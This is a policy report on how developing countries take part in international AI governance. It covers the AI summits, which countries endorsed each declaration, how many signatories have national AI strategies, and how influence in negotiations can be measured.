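# Developing countries in international AI safety diplomacy: who signs, who has a national AI strategy, and who has influence

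## What is international AI safety diplomacy, and what counts as taking part?

International AI safety diplomacy is governments' effort to agree on how to find, test for and limit the harms of artificial intelligence. The first summit of governments met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and nearly everything governments have agreed since then is voluntary. Developing countries, meaning those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, have attended from the beginning. Several least developed countries, the poorest and most vulnerable states on the official United Nations list, have also endorsed the newer agreements. Some writers group countries differently. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) uses "Global AI Majority" for the population of countries mainly in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia.

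### What governments mean by AI safety

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The governments at Bletchley warned that deliberate misuse or loss of human control could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Safety also had a wider meaning from the start, though it was secondary. The same governments listed bias, privacy and fairness among the problems to address, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity.

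Later summits gave more weight to goals other than safety. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in a declaration published by the UK government (2024). France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi does not contain the word "safety". The closest of the seven sections in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) is "Secure and Trusted AI". A separate commitment from the same summit, described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, concerns testing whether AI systems work in under-represented languages and cultures.

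The international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls the turn from safety to action "whiplash" and reports that many people who attended the Paris summit found it closer to a trade show than to a forum on managing AI.

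This widening probably lets developing countries contribute more, because a government with no frontier developer at home has more to offer on whether a model works in Hausa than on how to stop one escaping human control. The drawback for them is that a meeting on so many topics may settle very little about the most dangerous systems. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues made a version of this argument in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a policy memo from just before the Paris meeting. They wanted the summits to keep advanced AI at the centre because no other forum was dedicated to it.

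### The main forums

Governments talk about AI in dozens of places. Five matter most here:

- The AI summits are a series of government meetings that has passed through Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with Geneva to follow in June 2027. The host government does most of the organising.
- The United Nations process has two parts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a body of 40 experts.
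- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced the first international treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join.
- The network of AI safety institutes links public bodies that study and test advanced AI. Its name is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members.
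- The World AI Cooperation Organization is a new intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

Before the Bletchley summit, most of the important discussions took place in groups of rich countries such as the G7 and the OECD. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (Adan, 2023) gives three reasons policymakers preferred this. Small groups agree faster. The risks come mostly from the few countries that host leading developers, so agreement among them might deal with most of the danger. Rules can also spread to other countries later, as the European Union's data protection law did.

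Adan thought the case for including more countries was stronger than policymakers realised. AI capabilities spread, and a single country that fails to control, for example, software for designing biological weapons can undo everyone else's precautions. Countries that join early are also more likely to stay committed. Excluding countries leaves room for a rival coalition, and Adan cited China's efforts to win over the Global South. Three years later China had its own organisation, with Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among the founders. This fits Adan's prediction but does not show that exclusion was the cause, since Indonesia had attended Bletchley and also endorsed the New Delhi text.

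### Treaties, declarations and national strategies

The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states, whatever its title. It says a declaration is generally not binding, though it may carry political or moral force, and that states do not, strictly speaking, sign declarations. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), parties often choose the word "declaration" to make clear that they do not intend to be legally bound. News reports speak of countries "signing" both kinds of document, so "signatory" has come to include states that have only endorsed a political statement as well as those that have signed a treaty. A count of signatories therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of document it refers to.

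Even signing a treaty does not usually oblige a state to carry out its terms. The state must also ratify the treaty, which is the formal act of consenting to be bound, and the treaty takes legal effect only when enough states have ratified it. In the meantime, a state that has signed must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the first binding AI treaty, needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, so the convention was not yet in force.

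Declarations can still influence behavior. A government faces no penalty for ignoring one, but missing the deadline on a public promise is embarrassing. In Seoul, governments got leading AI companies to promise to present risk management frameworks at the next summit. Velasco and colleagues credit the regular meetings with turning early discussions into firmer commitments.

A national AI strategy is a domestic document that a government adopts to set national goals for AI and assign responsibility for them. Most strategies cover skills and research, data and computing power, the use of AI in public services, a few priority sectors such as health or farming, and some plan for ethics or regulation. The better ones also name a lead ministry and set a budget and timetable. A draft does not count as a strategy here because it commits no ministry to anything, and a general digital plan with a paragraph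 on AI does not count either.

National AI strategies matter to diplomacy for practical reasons. At Bletchley, governments resolved to build "risk-based policies across our countries" and to develop the public sector's ability to test AI, which they must then carry out at home. Without a strategy, it may be unclear which ministry is responsible for these commitments, or who should write the delegation's brief. But a country can have capable negotiators without a strategy, and it can have a strategy that nobody follows.

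### A ladder of participation

"Taking part" can mean simply attending a meeting or helping to write the agreement. This report distinguishes seven levels of participation: being invited, attending, speaking, signing, drafting, setting the agenda, and carrying out the agreement.

Countries can take part in AI summits by being invited, and hosts have largely decided whom to invite. Britain broke with the rich-country clubs by inviting China and a number of Global South countries to Bletchley, but it could have chosen differently, and so could future hosts. Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks, with a core group to handle advanced AI and a broader set of countries to discuss its opportunities. Their possible criteria for joining the core group include national AI capabilities and jurisdiction over leading developers. Few developing countries would meet these criteria.

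A country can be present at a summit without taking part in every session. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all represented at Bletchley, but on the second day a smaller group met with AI companies to discuss testing new models before and after release. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the chair's statement of what that session agreed, lists the governments of ten high-income countries and the European Union. The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session in Seoul six months later. Rwanda appears only in the next day's ministerial statement, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) published.

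Speaking puts a position on the record, but nobody is obliged to respond. During the UN Global Dialogue, two coalitions of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement about corporate concentration and unequal access to resources, as CADE reported in *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. Member states can make the same complaint from the floor.

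A country can attend a summit without signing its declaration. Ethiopia and Mozambique, both least developed countries, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris summit but refused to sign the joint statement (Business Standard, 2025). A small state's refusal may go unnoticed, whereas one from a country that hosts frontier developers makes news around the world.

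A country can take part by helping to draft a text. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention, although none of them is a member of the organisation. Before the Paris summit, a working group of 29 states met for seven months to look for points of consensus on AI governance. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described the group in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Merely receiving a draft is a weaker form of participation. The Council of the EU sent its members the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) three days before the Paris summit opened, as a text "to be adopted". Those members may have contributed earlier, but they had little time left to rewrite it.

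A country can take part by setting the agenda. India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the New Delhi summit, where the declaration follows the seven pillars of India's programme. Its first section after the preamble covers access to AI resources and their affordability. Countries negotiating such a document start from the host's priorities.

A country can take part by helping to carry out technical work. Kenya is the only developing country among the ten members of the network of AI institutes, so its officials can help decide how governments measure what an AI system can do. This work is slow and may well last longer than any summit communiqué.

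Countries do not always reach the rungs in order. Of the five Latin American countries that negotiated the Council of Europe treaty, only Uruguay had signed it by October 2026. Signing is also a lower rung than newspaper coverage suggests, because a state can endorse a text it did not help write. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that although companies and campaigners take part, states keep the decisive say over agenda-setting, negotiation and implementation. Those are the top three rungs, and a country that only signs has little part in any of them.

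### Influence, and how to measure it

A country has influence when its action changes an agenda, text, institution or rule in a way that would not otherwise have happened. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe, for example, whether the New Delhi summit's declaration would have been different without Brazil.

Political scientists who study lobbying have struggled with the same problem and have settled on three methods for measuring influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) reviews all three. The paper covers pressure groups in Brussels, which lack the votes and vetoes that states sometimes have, but its reasoning applies well enough to states.

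Process tracing follows the chain of events that led to a decision. The researcher establishes what an actor wanted, what it did to get it, whom it could reach, how the decision-makers responded, and whether the result reflects the request. In diplomacy, this relies on drafts, submissions and interviews. Done well, process tracing provides the most convincing evidence, because the researcher can test rival explanations one at a time. But much negotiation happens in private, and a researcher who finds no trace of a country's intervention may wrongly conclude that there was none. Drafts can also be hard to obtain. The revised New Delhi text sent to EU governments, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), carried a notice that it was for "a specific community of recipients". Interviews fill some gaps, but diplomats forget, and they have reasons to exaggerate or play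 down what they did. Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence.

Preference attainment ignores the process and compares the outcome with what each actor asked for. One version, which Dür takes from Schneider and Baltz, measures how far the outcome moved towards an actor:

influence score = |actor's ideal − starting position| − |actor's ideal − final position|

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how firmly a text commits rich countries to sharing computing power. A country wants 10, the first draft is at 4 and the final text is at 7. The gap has shrunk by 3 points, from 6 to 3, so the country scores 3. The method works across many issues and picks up influence that leaves no written record. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, reports that the lobbying literature has recently converged on it.

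But a second country that also wanted 10 and stayed silent throughout scores 3 as well. So does a third, much more powerful country whose demand may have been the real reason for the change. A small state can get what it wanted because a stronger state wanted it too, and the score does not separate this luck from influence. This is the main risk in measuring developing countries' influence at a summit with a large and sympathetic host. Dür expects preference attainment to overestimate influence in general.

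The method can also understate influence. A country that prevents a worse clause may score nothing, because the text did not change. Some versions of the method score actors on how close their positions are to the final text, not on how far they shifted it. Dür cites a study of the 1992 climate convention that used such a version and rated the United States as substantially less influential than the European Union or Japan, and only slightly more influential than the oil exporters. Dür attributes this to the measure penalising extreme positions. A government that demanded a binding treaty and secured only a somewhat stronger declaration would score poorly, even though it had changed the text. The method can also mislead if it treats all demands as equally important, since a country that loses on eight points out of ten may have won the two it cared about.

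The remaining way to measure influence is to survey participants about their own influence and each other's, or to survey outside experts. This "attributed influence" is easy to collect and in principle covers private conversations and threats as well as formal proposals, but it measures reputation. Dür notes that campaign groups and business lobbyists in European trade policy each complain of the other side's power. Experts tend to repeat common beliefs, for instance that large companies are powerful. In AI diplomacy the equivalent belief is that only the United States and China matter, so a survey would be a poor way to discover an exception.

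Dür advises combining methods, since one that underestimates influence and one that overestimates it may correct each other. This takes more work per case, and there is no rule for resolving conflicting results. Persuasive evidence that a developing country changed an AI agreement would be a combination of four things, which few claims about AI summits have: an early draft without a clause, a dated proposal for the clause from that country, a later draft that contains it, and a negotiator from another delegation who remembers it the same way.

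## Which developing countries have joined which agreements?

Of the 193 UN members, 97 have endorsed at least one AI summit declaration. Of those 97, 46 are developing countries, and for 26 of them the first they endorsed was the New Delhi text of February 2026. The most commonly quoted statistic, which is older, is that 118 countries, most of them developing, were party to none of seven AI governance initiatives, while seven countries were party to all of them.

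### Where the figure of 118 comes from

The figure comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The Advisory Body, a group of experts formed in October 2023, chose seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted which member states were party to each:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
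- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a network of governments linked to the OECD (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

Participation varied widely by region. All 29 countries in the UN's Western European and Others group were party to at least one initiative, while 48 of the 54 countries in the African group were party to none.

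Both headline numbers depend heavily on which agreements the Advisory Body included. Only G7 members could be party to the G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have joined everything. The Advisory Body's count of 118 excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI and one on capacity-building. It also excluded regional agreements and gave no country credit merely for belonging to the European Union or the African Union. Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) noted that the General Assembly had adopted the first of those resolutions by consensus. If joining a consensus counts as taking part, including that resolution would have cut the 118 to zero.

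The figure therefore measures exclusion from agreements made outside the UN. That is reasonable, but people who repeat the number tend to leave out the qualification. For example, a UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* referred only to "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives".

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, also changed the sample. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) repeats the figure of 118 but describes the finished Council of Europe treaty instead of the group that drafted it, and the Seoul leaders' declaration instead of the ministers' statement. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru helped draft the treaty but have not signed it, and no developing country joined the leaders' declaration, so a fresh count using UNCTAD's list would probably have exceeded 118.

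A bigger problem is that the sample ends in May 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Since then, 31 of the 118 countries have endorsed one or both of the texts from those summits, which leaves 87. Nine months after the Paris summit, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) still described 118 member states as "completely absent".

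### The summit lists

Governments have endorsed five texts at four summits, because Seoul produced one for leaders and another for ministers.

| Text | Date | Total signatories | Developing countries | Least developed countries | UN members new to the summit texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 29 (28 countries, EU) | 10 | 1 | 28 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 11 (10 countries, EU) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
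| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 28 (27 countries, EU) | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 60 (58 countries, EU, African Union Commission) | 18 | 4 | 33 |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 92 (90 countries, EU, IFAD) | 41 | 10 | 34 |

IFAD is the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The developing-country column uses the World Bank's July 2025 income groups and includes any country the Bank leaves unclassified. The next column uses the UN list as it stood in February 2026, when it included Bangladesh and Nepal.

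Countries also move between income groups. Bulgaria, Costa Rica and Russia have become high-income countries since the Bletchley summit. Using the income groups in force in 2023, the New Delhi figure would be 44 instead of 41.

The number of developing countries signing has grown fourfold since Bletchley, but their share of signatories has not risen steadily. It was 36% at Bletchley, 31% in Paris and 46% in New Delhi. The list of signatories doubled in length in Paris, where 21 of the 33 newcomers were EU members. Even the New Delhi share is well below developing countries' share of UN membership, which is about two-thirds.

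The Paris total is uncertain. The list published with the AI Action Summit (2025) statement has 60 names, including the Vatican, which is not a UN member. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61, a figure it attributes to the French presidency, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the presidency had said more countries could join, so late additions are the most likely explanation. Any developing countries that joined late would raise the Paris figure of 18.

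India announced 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026. Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The headline's "91 Nations" is slightly wrong because the total included the EU and IFAD. The official AI Impact Summit (2026) list on the Indian foreign ministry's website now has 92 names. The extra name appears to be Colombia, which is not among the three named additions or on an earlier AI Impact Summit list of 89 that the Indian embassy in Belgrade posted.

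### Regulars and newcomers

India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine have endorsed a text at each of the four summits. Rwanda is the only least developed country to have done so, and no other had endorsed any summit text before Paris.

Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines have each endorsed texts at three summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that China skipped Seoul and returned in Paris. Brazil did the same. Nigeria endorsed the first three ministerial-level texts but is not on the New Delhi list. Türkiye is on only the Bletchley and Seoul lists.

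Nine developing countries first joined an agreement in Paris. Armenia, Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Senegal and Serbia later endorsed the New Delhi text, while Djibouti, South Africa and Thailand did not. A missing endorsement doesn't necessarily mean a government refused, since it may have sent nobody or may be slow to join. New Zealand, for example, joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, nearly a year after the summit, according to the UK government.

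The 26 developing countries that appeared for the first time in New Delhi are:

- **Africa:** Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Mozambique and Tanzania
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Bangladesh, Bhutan, Fiji, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Bolivia, Colombia, Cuba, Guatemala, Paraguay, Peru and Suriname
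- **Europe:** Albania

Seven of them are least developed countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nepal and Tanzania.

The host seems to affect which countries sign. Five of the newcomers are India's South Asian neighbours, just as France brought in the whole of the EU. But Pakistan did not endorse the New Delhi text, and some of these governments might have joined by 2026 whoever was hosting. If hosts do matter this much, the number of signatories may fall at the next summit in Geneva, since nothing obliges the 26 newcomers to return.

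### Who is still outside

The last column of the summit table gives the number of countries that have endorsed anything at all:

28 + 0 + 2 + 33 + 34 = 97 UN members

193 − 97 = 96 UN members outside every summit declaration

The figure of 96 is not directly comparable with the 118, because the Advisory Body also counted older initiatives such as the OECD and G20 principles. Nine of the 96 countries were party to one of those: Argentina and eight European states (Andorra, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and San Marino). The other 87 countries have joined none of the original seven initiatives or the two later summit texts.

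| UN regional group | Members | Outside the seven initiatives (2024) | Outside the seven plus Paris and New Delhi | Outside all summit declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 39 | 39 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 29 | 29 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 18 | 19 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **193** | **118** | **87** | **96** |

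Asia has changed most. Fifteen of its countries have left the "party to none" group since 2024, compared with nine in Africa, where almost three-quarters of governments have still endorsed none of the agreements. The African Union Commission signed in Paris, and a more generous method would count its signature for the whole continent. The Advisory Body's rule was not to do this, which seems right because the Commission cannot promise what national governments, such as those of Chad or Zambia, will do about AI.

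Of the 96 countries that have not endorsed any summit declaration, 83 are developing countries and 13 are high-income, including Qatar, Kuwait and Panama. The poorest countries are the most likely to be missing. Of the 44 countries classed as least developed in February 2026, 33 had endorsed no summit text.

Pakistan, Viet Nam and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are not on any of the lists, although each has roughly 100 million people or more. Ghana, Malaysia and Argentina are also missing from all of them. Some absent countries, including Pakistan and Laos, helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

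### The "6 of 40" finding

People often quote a second statistic alongside the 118. The World Internet Conference, citing the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), states that only six of 40 countries surveyed have signed all five key international AI safety declarations and initiatives. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced the index and co-led the World Internet Conference's study, so the study does not independently confirm the index's figure.

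The six are France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All are high-income countries. But the five items are an odd mixture, and only four of them are texts:

- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement
- the 2023 Call to Action on responsible military AI
- the 2024 Blueprint for Action from the same military series
- the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in 2024

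The AI summits do not cover military AI. A note to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits. The fifth item was a meeting of a network with only ten members. One of them is the EU, so at most nine countries could have scored five out of five as members. Canada attended but missed a full score because it had not endorsed the 2024 military text.

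Twelve of the 40 countries are developing countries. China, India, Indonesia and Türkiye each had two of the five items, and Brazil and Mexico each had one. Argentina, Colombia, Malaysia, Peru, South Africa and Thailand had none. Colombia, Peru, South Africa and Thailand have since endorsed the Paris or New Delhi text, but Argentina and Malaysia have endorsed neither.

The sample is also a poor guide to the developing world. It includes no least developed countries and only one country in sub-Saharan Africa, South Africa. It omits Kenya, which would have scored at least three because it belongs to the network of institutes and had endorsed both the Bletchley and Seoul texts. China, the highest-scoring developing country in the overall index, got two.

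### What a signature commits a country to

Because the summit declarations are non-binding, a government that endorses one does not have to pass a law, spend money or report on its progress, and no international body checks whether it has kept its commitments. The Council of the European Union, in *End of written procedure* (2025), filed the Paris statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

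The summit lists use different words for joining, but the practical effect is the same. At Bletchley the UK government listed "the countries represented", and in Seoul the ministers' names are in the opening sentence. The Paris list uses the heading "signatory countries", and the New Delhi list uses "endorsing countries/international organizations".

Some of the promises are still specific enough that governments can be asked what they did to keep them. In Seoul, ministers from 27 governments planned to work on defining the point at which the risks from a frontier model become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

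Other passages apply mainly to rich countries. The same ministers recognised their role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". Rwanda, unlike the United States, has no frontier developer, so this passage has almost no bearing on it.

The New Delhi declaration commits its signatories to less. They only "take note" of most of the initiatives that India launched at the summit, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without approving it. Ethiopia's endorsement of the declaration therefore does not mean that it supports, for example, the accompanying charter on spreading access to AI, which is itself voluntary.

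More countries have signed over time, probably in large part because signing commits them to little. The United States refused to sign in Paris and then endorsed the New Delhi text, alongside China, Cuba, Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine. Governments with so little in common can usually agree only on a text that requires very little of them.

Some governments have signed texts that were already finished. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi Declaration after the summit ended, and New Zealand accepted the Bletchley text as it stood. A government can sign a finished text with one letter from its foreign ministry, whether or not it has a national AI strategy.

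## How many signatories have no national AI strategy?

At least nine (22%) of the 41 developing countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration had no adopted national AI strategy. The true number is probably higher, because 19 of the 41 are not classified below. For Africa, a dated list allows a full count. Five of the 11 African signatories had no adopted strategy, compared with 31 of the 42 African countries that did not sign. African countries with a strategy were about two and a half times as likely to sign as those without one, but the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance.

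### The global figures

The most widely quoted figures come from UNCTAD. UNCTAD's *AI market projected to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033* gives the share of countries that had a national AI strategy by 2023:

- two-thirds of developed countries
- 30% of developing countries, leaving out the least developed
- 12% of least developed countries

In its full report, UNCTAD put the world total at 89 strategies at the end of 2023, six of them from least developed countries. (Six out of the 45 countries then on the UN list is 13%, so the two figures differ by less than one country.)

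UNCTAD's "developing countries" are not quite the ones in this report. They include Singapore, for example, which the World Bank classes as high-income.

The bigger problem is that the figures are old. UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* still put the share of developing countries with a strategy at "fewer than a third" in October 2025, and UNCTAD's *Ensuring AI benefits everyone is key to development in the global South* gives the 12% figure in the present tense, without a year. Many governments have written strategies since 2023. The strategy dates in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* imply that 8 African countries had one at the end of 2023 and 17 had one by April 2026.

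Seven of those 17 are least developed countries: Benin, Ethiopia, Lesotho, Mauritania, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. Nepal has also adopted a framework, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. That makes at least 8 of the 44 countries on the UN list in February 2026, or 18%. The 12% figure is therefore too low today, though most of the least developed countries still have no strategy.

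Stanford HAI maps national AI strategies by year of adoption. More than half of those adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, and Stanford HAI lists Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica among the places with new strategies. It warns that the data cover what governments have published, not whether they have carried out their plans.

The map builds on data from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that ranks governments on their readiness to use AI. In the latest edition of its ranking, which covers 195 countries, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) report that 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have a strategy or are developing one, that most small Pacific island states have none, and that Afghanistan and Turkmenistan have no formal AI strategy or plan.

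These sources are less independent than they look. UNCTAD took its 2023 figures from Stanford's 2024 index, and Stanford's 2026 map is based on Oxford Insights, so an error in one source can easily appear in another.

### Why the counts differ

Four sources have counted African AI strategies since mid-2025. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) found 13 countries with strategies or draft policies in July 2025. Intelpoint's *Only 16 African countries have launched national AI strategies* counted 16 for the same month.

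| Source | Date | Area | What it counts | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okolo and Raji | July 2025 | Africa | Strategies or draft policies | 13 |
| Intelpoint | July 2025 | Africa | Launched strategies | 16 |
| Iida and colleagues | January 2026 | Sub-Saharan Africa | In place or under development | 29 |
| OECD | April 2026 | Africa | Adopted strategies | 17 |

Unfinished strategies explain much of the difference between the counts. The OECD lists South Africa, Togo and Uganda as still working on a strategy or policy framework, and including them would raise its total to 20. Sixteen of those 20 are in sub-Saharan Africa, so Iida and colleagues must have found work under way in about 13 countries that the OECD does not list. A government can start a strategy by appointing a committee, and researchers have to decide how much must be written before they count it.

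But drafts do not explain why Okolo and Raji have the lowest figure, because their count includes drafts. The OECD's list of adopted strategies has all 13 of their countries, plus Côte d'Ivoire, Libya, Mauritania and Zimbabwe. The OECD dates Mauritania's strategy to 2024, before Okolo and Raji made their count, so they may have missed it or judged the document differently.

Dates are also unreliable. According to the Tashkent Times, Oxford Insights' 2024 edition listed Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia as having formalised their AI plans that year, but the OECD dates Ghana's strategy to 2023 and Nigeria's to 2025. Intelpoint describes Nigeria both as still drafting its strategy and as having launched it. The OECD's table shows Zimbabwe adopting a strategy in 2023 and again in 2026, and it lists Lesotho under both "adopted" and "under development".

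Some of the strategies counted are old. Mauritius published its strategy in 2018 and intends to update it in 2026. Okolo and Raji still count it, as does the OECD, although it predates ChatGPT by four years. Iida and colleagues describe commitments that Türkiye made in its strategy several years ago as unfulfilled. There is no common rule for when a strategy expires, and applying one would lower every total of countries with a strategy.

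Counting general digital plans would have the opposite effect. Tonga and the Solomon Islands address AI within broader digital strategies, which do not qualify under the definition used here. In *数字战略的投资维度*, a brief on investment in digital strategies, UNCTAD (2025) found that 80% of least developed countries had a national digital strategy by 2024. Not all of those strategies mention AI, but counting the ones that do could produce a figure far above 12% without any government having done more about AI.

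### Sorting the New Delhi signatories

Of the 90 countries on the AI Impact Summit list, 41 are developing countries. This count includes Ethiopia, which the World Bank left unclassified in July 2025. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries moved up an income group in July 2026, but none became high-income and no country moved down, so the count is still 41. Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status* (2026) reports that Ethiopia is now classed as low-income.

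The table sorts the signatories by the state of their strategies. The sorting and all the calculations that follow are this report's own.

| Status | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted (12) | Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal | OECD |
| | Colombia, Cuba, Peru | Iida and colleagues |
| | Nepal, Sri Lanka | Stanford HAI |
| | Uzbekistan | Tashkent Times |
| Draft or announced (3) | Albania, Kazakhstan | Iida and colleagues |
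| | Mexico | Stanford HAI |
| None (6) | Botswana, Gambia, Morocco, Mozambique, Tanzania | Not on the OECD list |
| | Fiji | Iida and colleagues |
| Sources conflict (1) | Ukraine | See below |
| Unsorted (19) | Armenia, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Bolivia, Brazil, Cambodia, China, Guatemala, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Paraguay, Philippines, Serbia, Suriname, Tajikistan | |

Fiji plans to publish its first strategy in 2027, and Albania announced in August 2025 that its first was forthcoming. It is less clear whether Ukraine has one. Iida and colleagues report that it launched a national strategy in November 2025, but in *+14 spots in a year*, an announcement about their ranking, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation listed the strategy among the things it still planned to present.

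The six countries with no strategy and the three with drafts make up the minimum of nine. The maximum is 29, which assumes that Ukraine and all 19 unsorted countries lack one:

41 − 12 = 29 countries, or 71%

This figure is certainly too high, because the unsorted group includes China, India and Brazil, which all rank in the top 30 of the Oxford Insights index. The group also includes Myanmar and Suriname, so the real figure is likely to be some way above nine. Narrowing the range would require a dated list like the OECD's for Asia and for Latin America.

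Ten of the signatories are least developed countries. Four of them (Ethiopia, Nepal, Rwanda and Senegal) had adopted a national AI strategy, and three (Gambia, Mozambique and Tanzania) had not. The other three (Bangladesh, Cambodia and Myanmar) are not classified either way.

### Did countries with a strategy sign more often?

Counting signatories without a strategy shows little until the same count exists for countries that did not sign. The OECD's list makes that possible for Africa. The continent has 54 UN members, and all but Seychelles are developing countries, which leaves 53. They fall into four groups:

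- **Adopted a strategy and signed (6):** Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal
- **Adopted a strategy and did not sign (11):** Algeria, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Lesotho, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria, Tunisia, Zambia and Zimbabwe
- **No adopted strategy and signed (5):** Botswana, Gambia, Morocco, Mozambique and Tanzania
- **No adopted strategy and did not sign (31):** Angola, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Cabo Verde, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, Comoros, both Congos, Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Namibia, Niger, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Africa, South Sudan, Sudan, Togo and Uganda

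| | Signed | Did not sign | Total | Share that signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted strategy** | 6 | 11 | 17 | 35% |
| **No adopted strategy** | 5 | 31 | 36 | 14% |
| **Total** | 11 | 42 | 53 | 21% |

The comparison is between the two rates of signing:

(6 ÷ 17) ÷ (5 ÷ 36) = 0.353 ÷ 0.139 = 2.5

African countries with an adopted strategy were 2.5 times as likely to sign as those without one. Still, 45% of signatories had no adopted strategy, compared with 74% of non-signatories.

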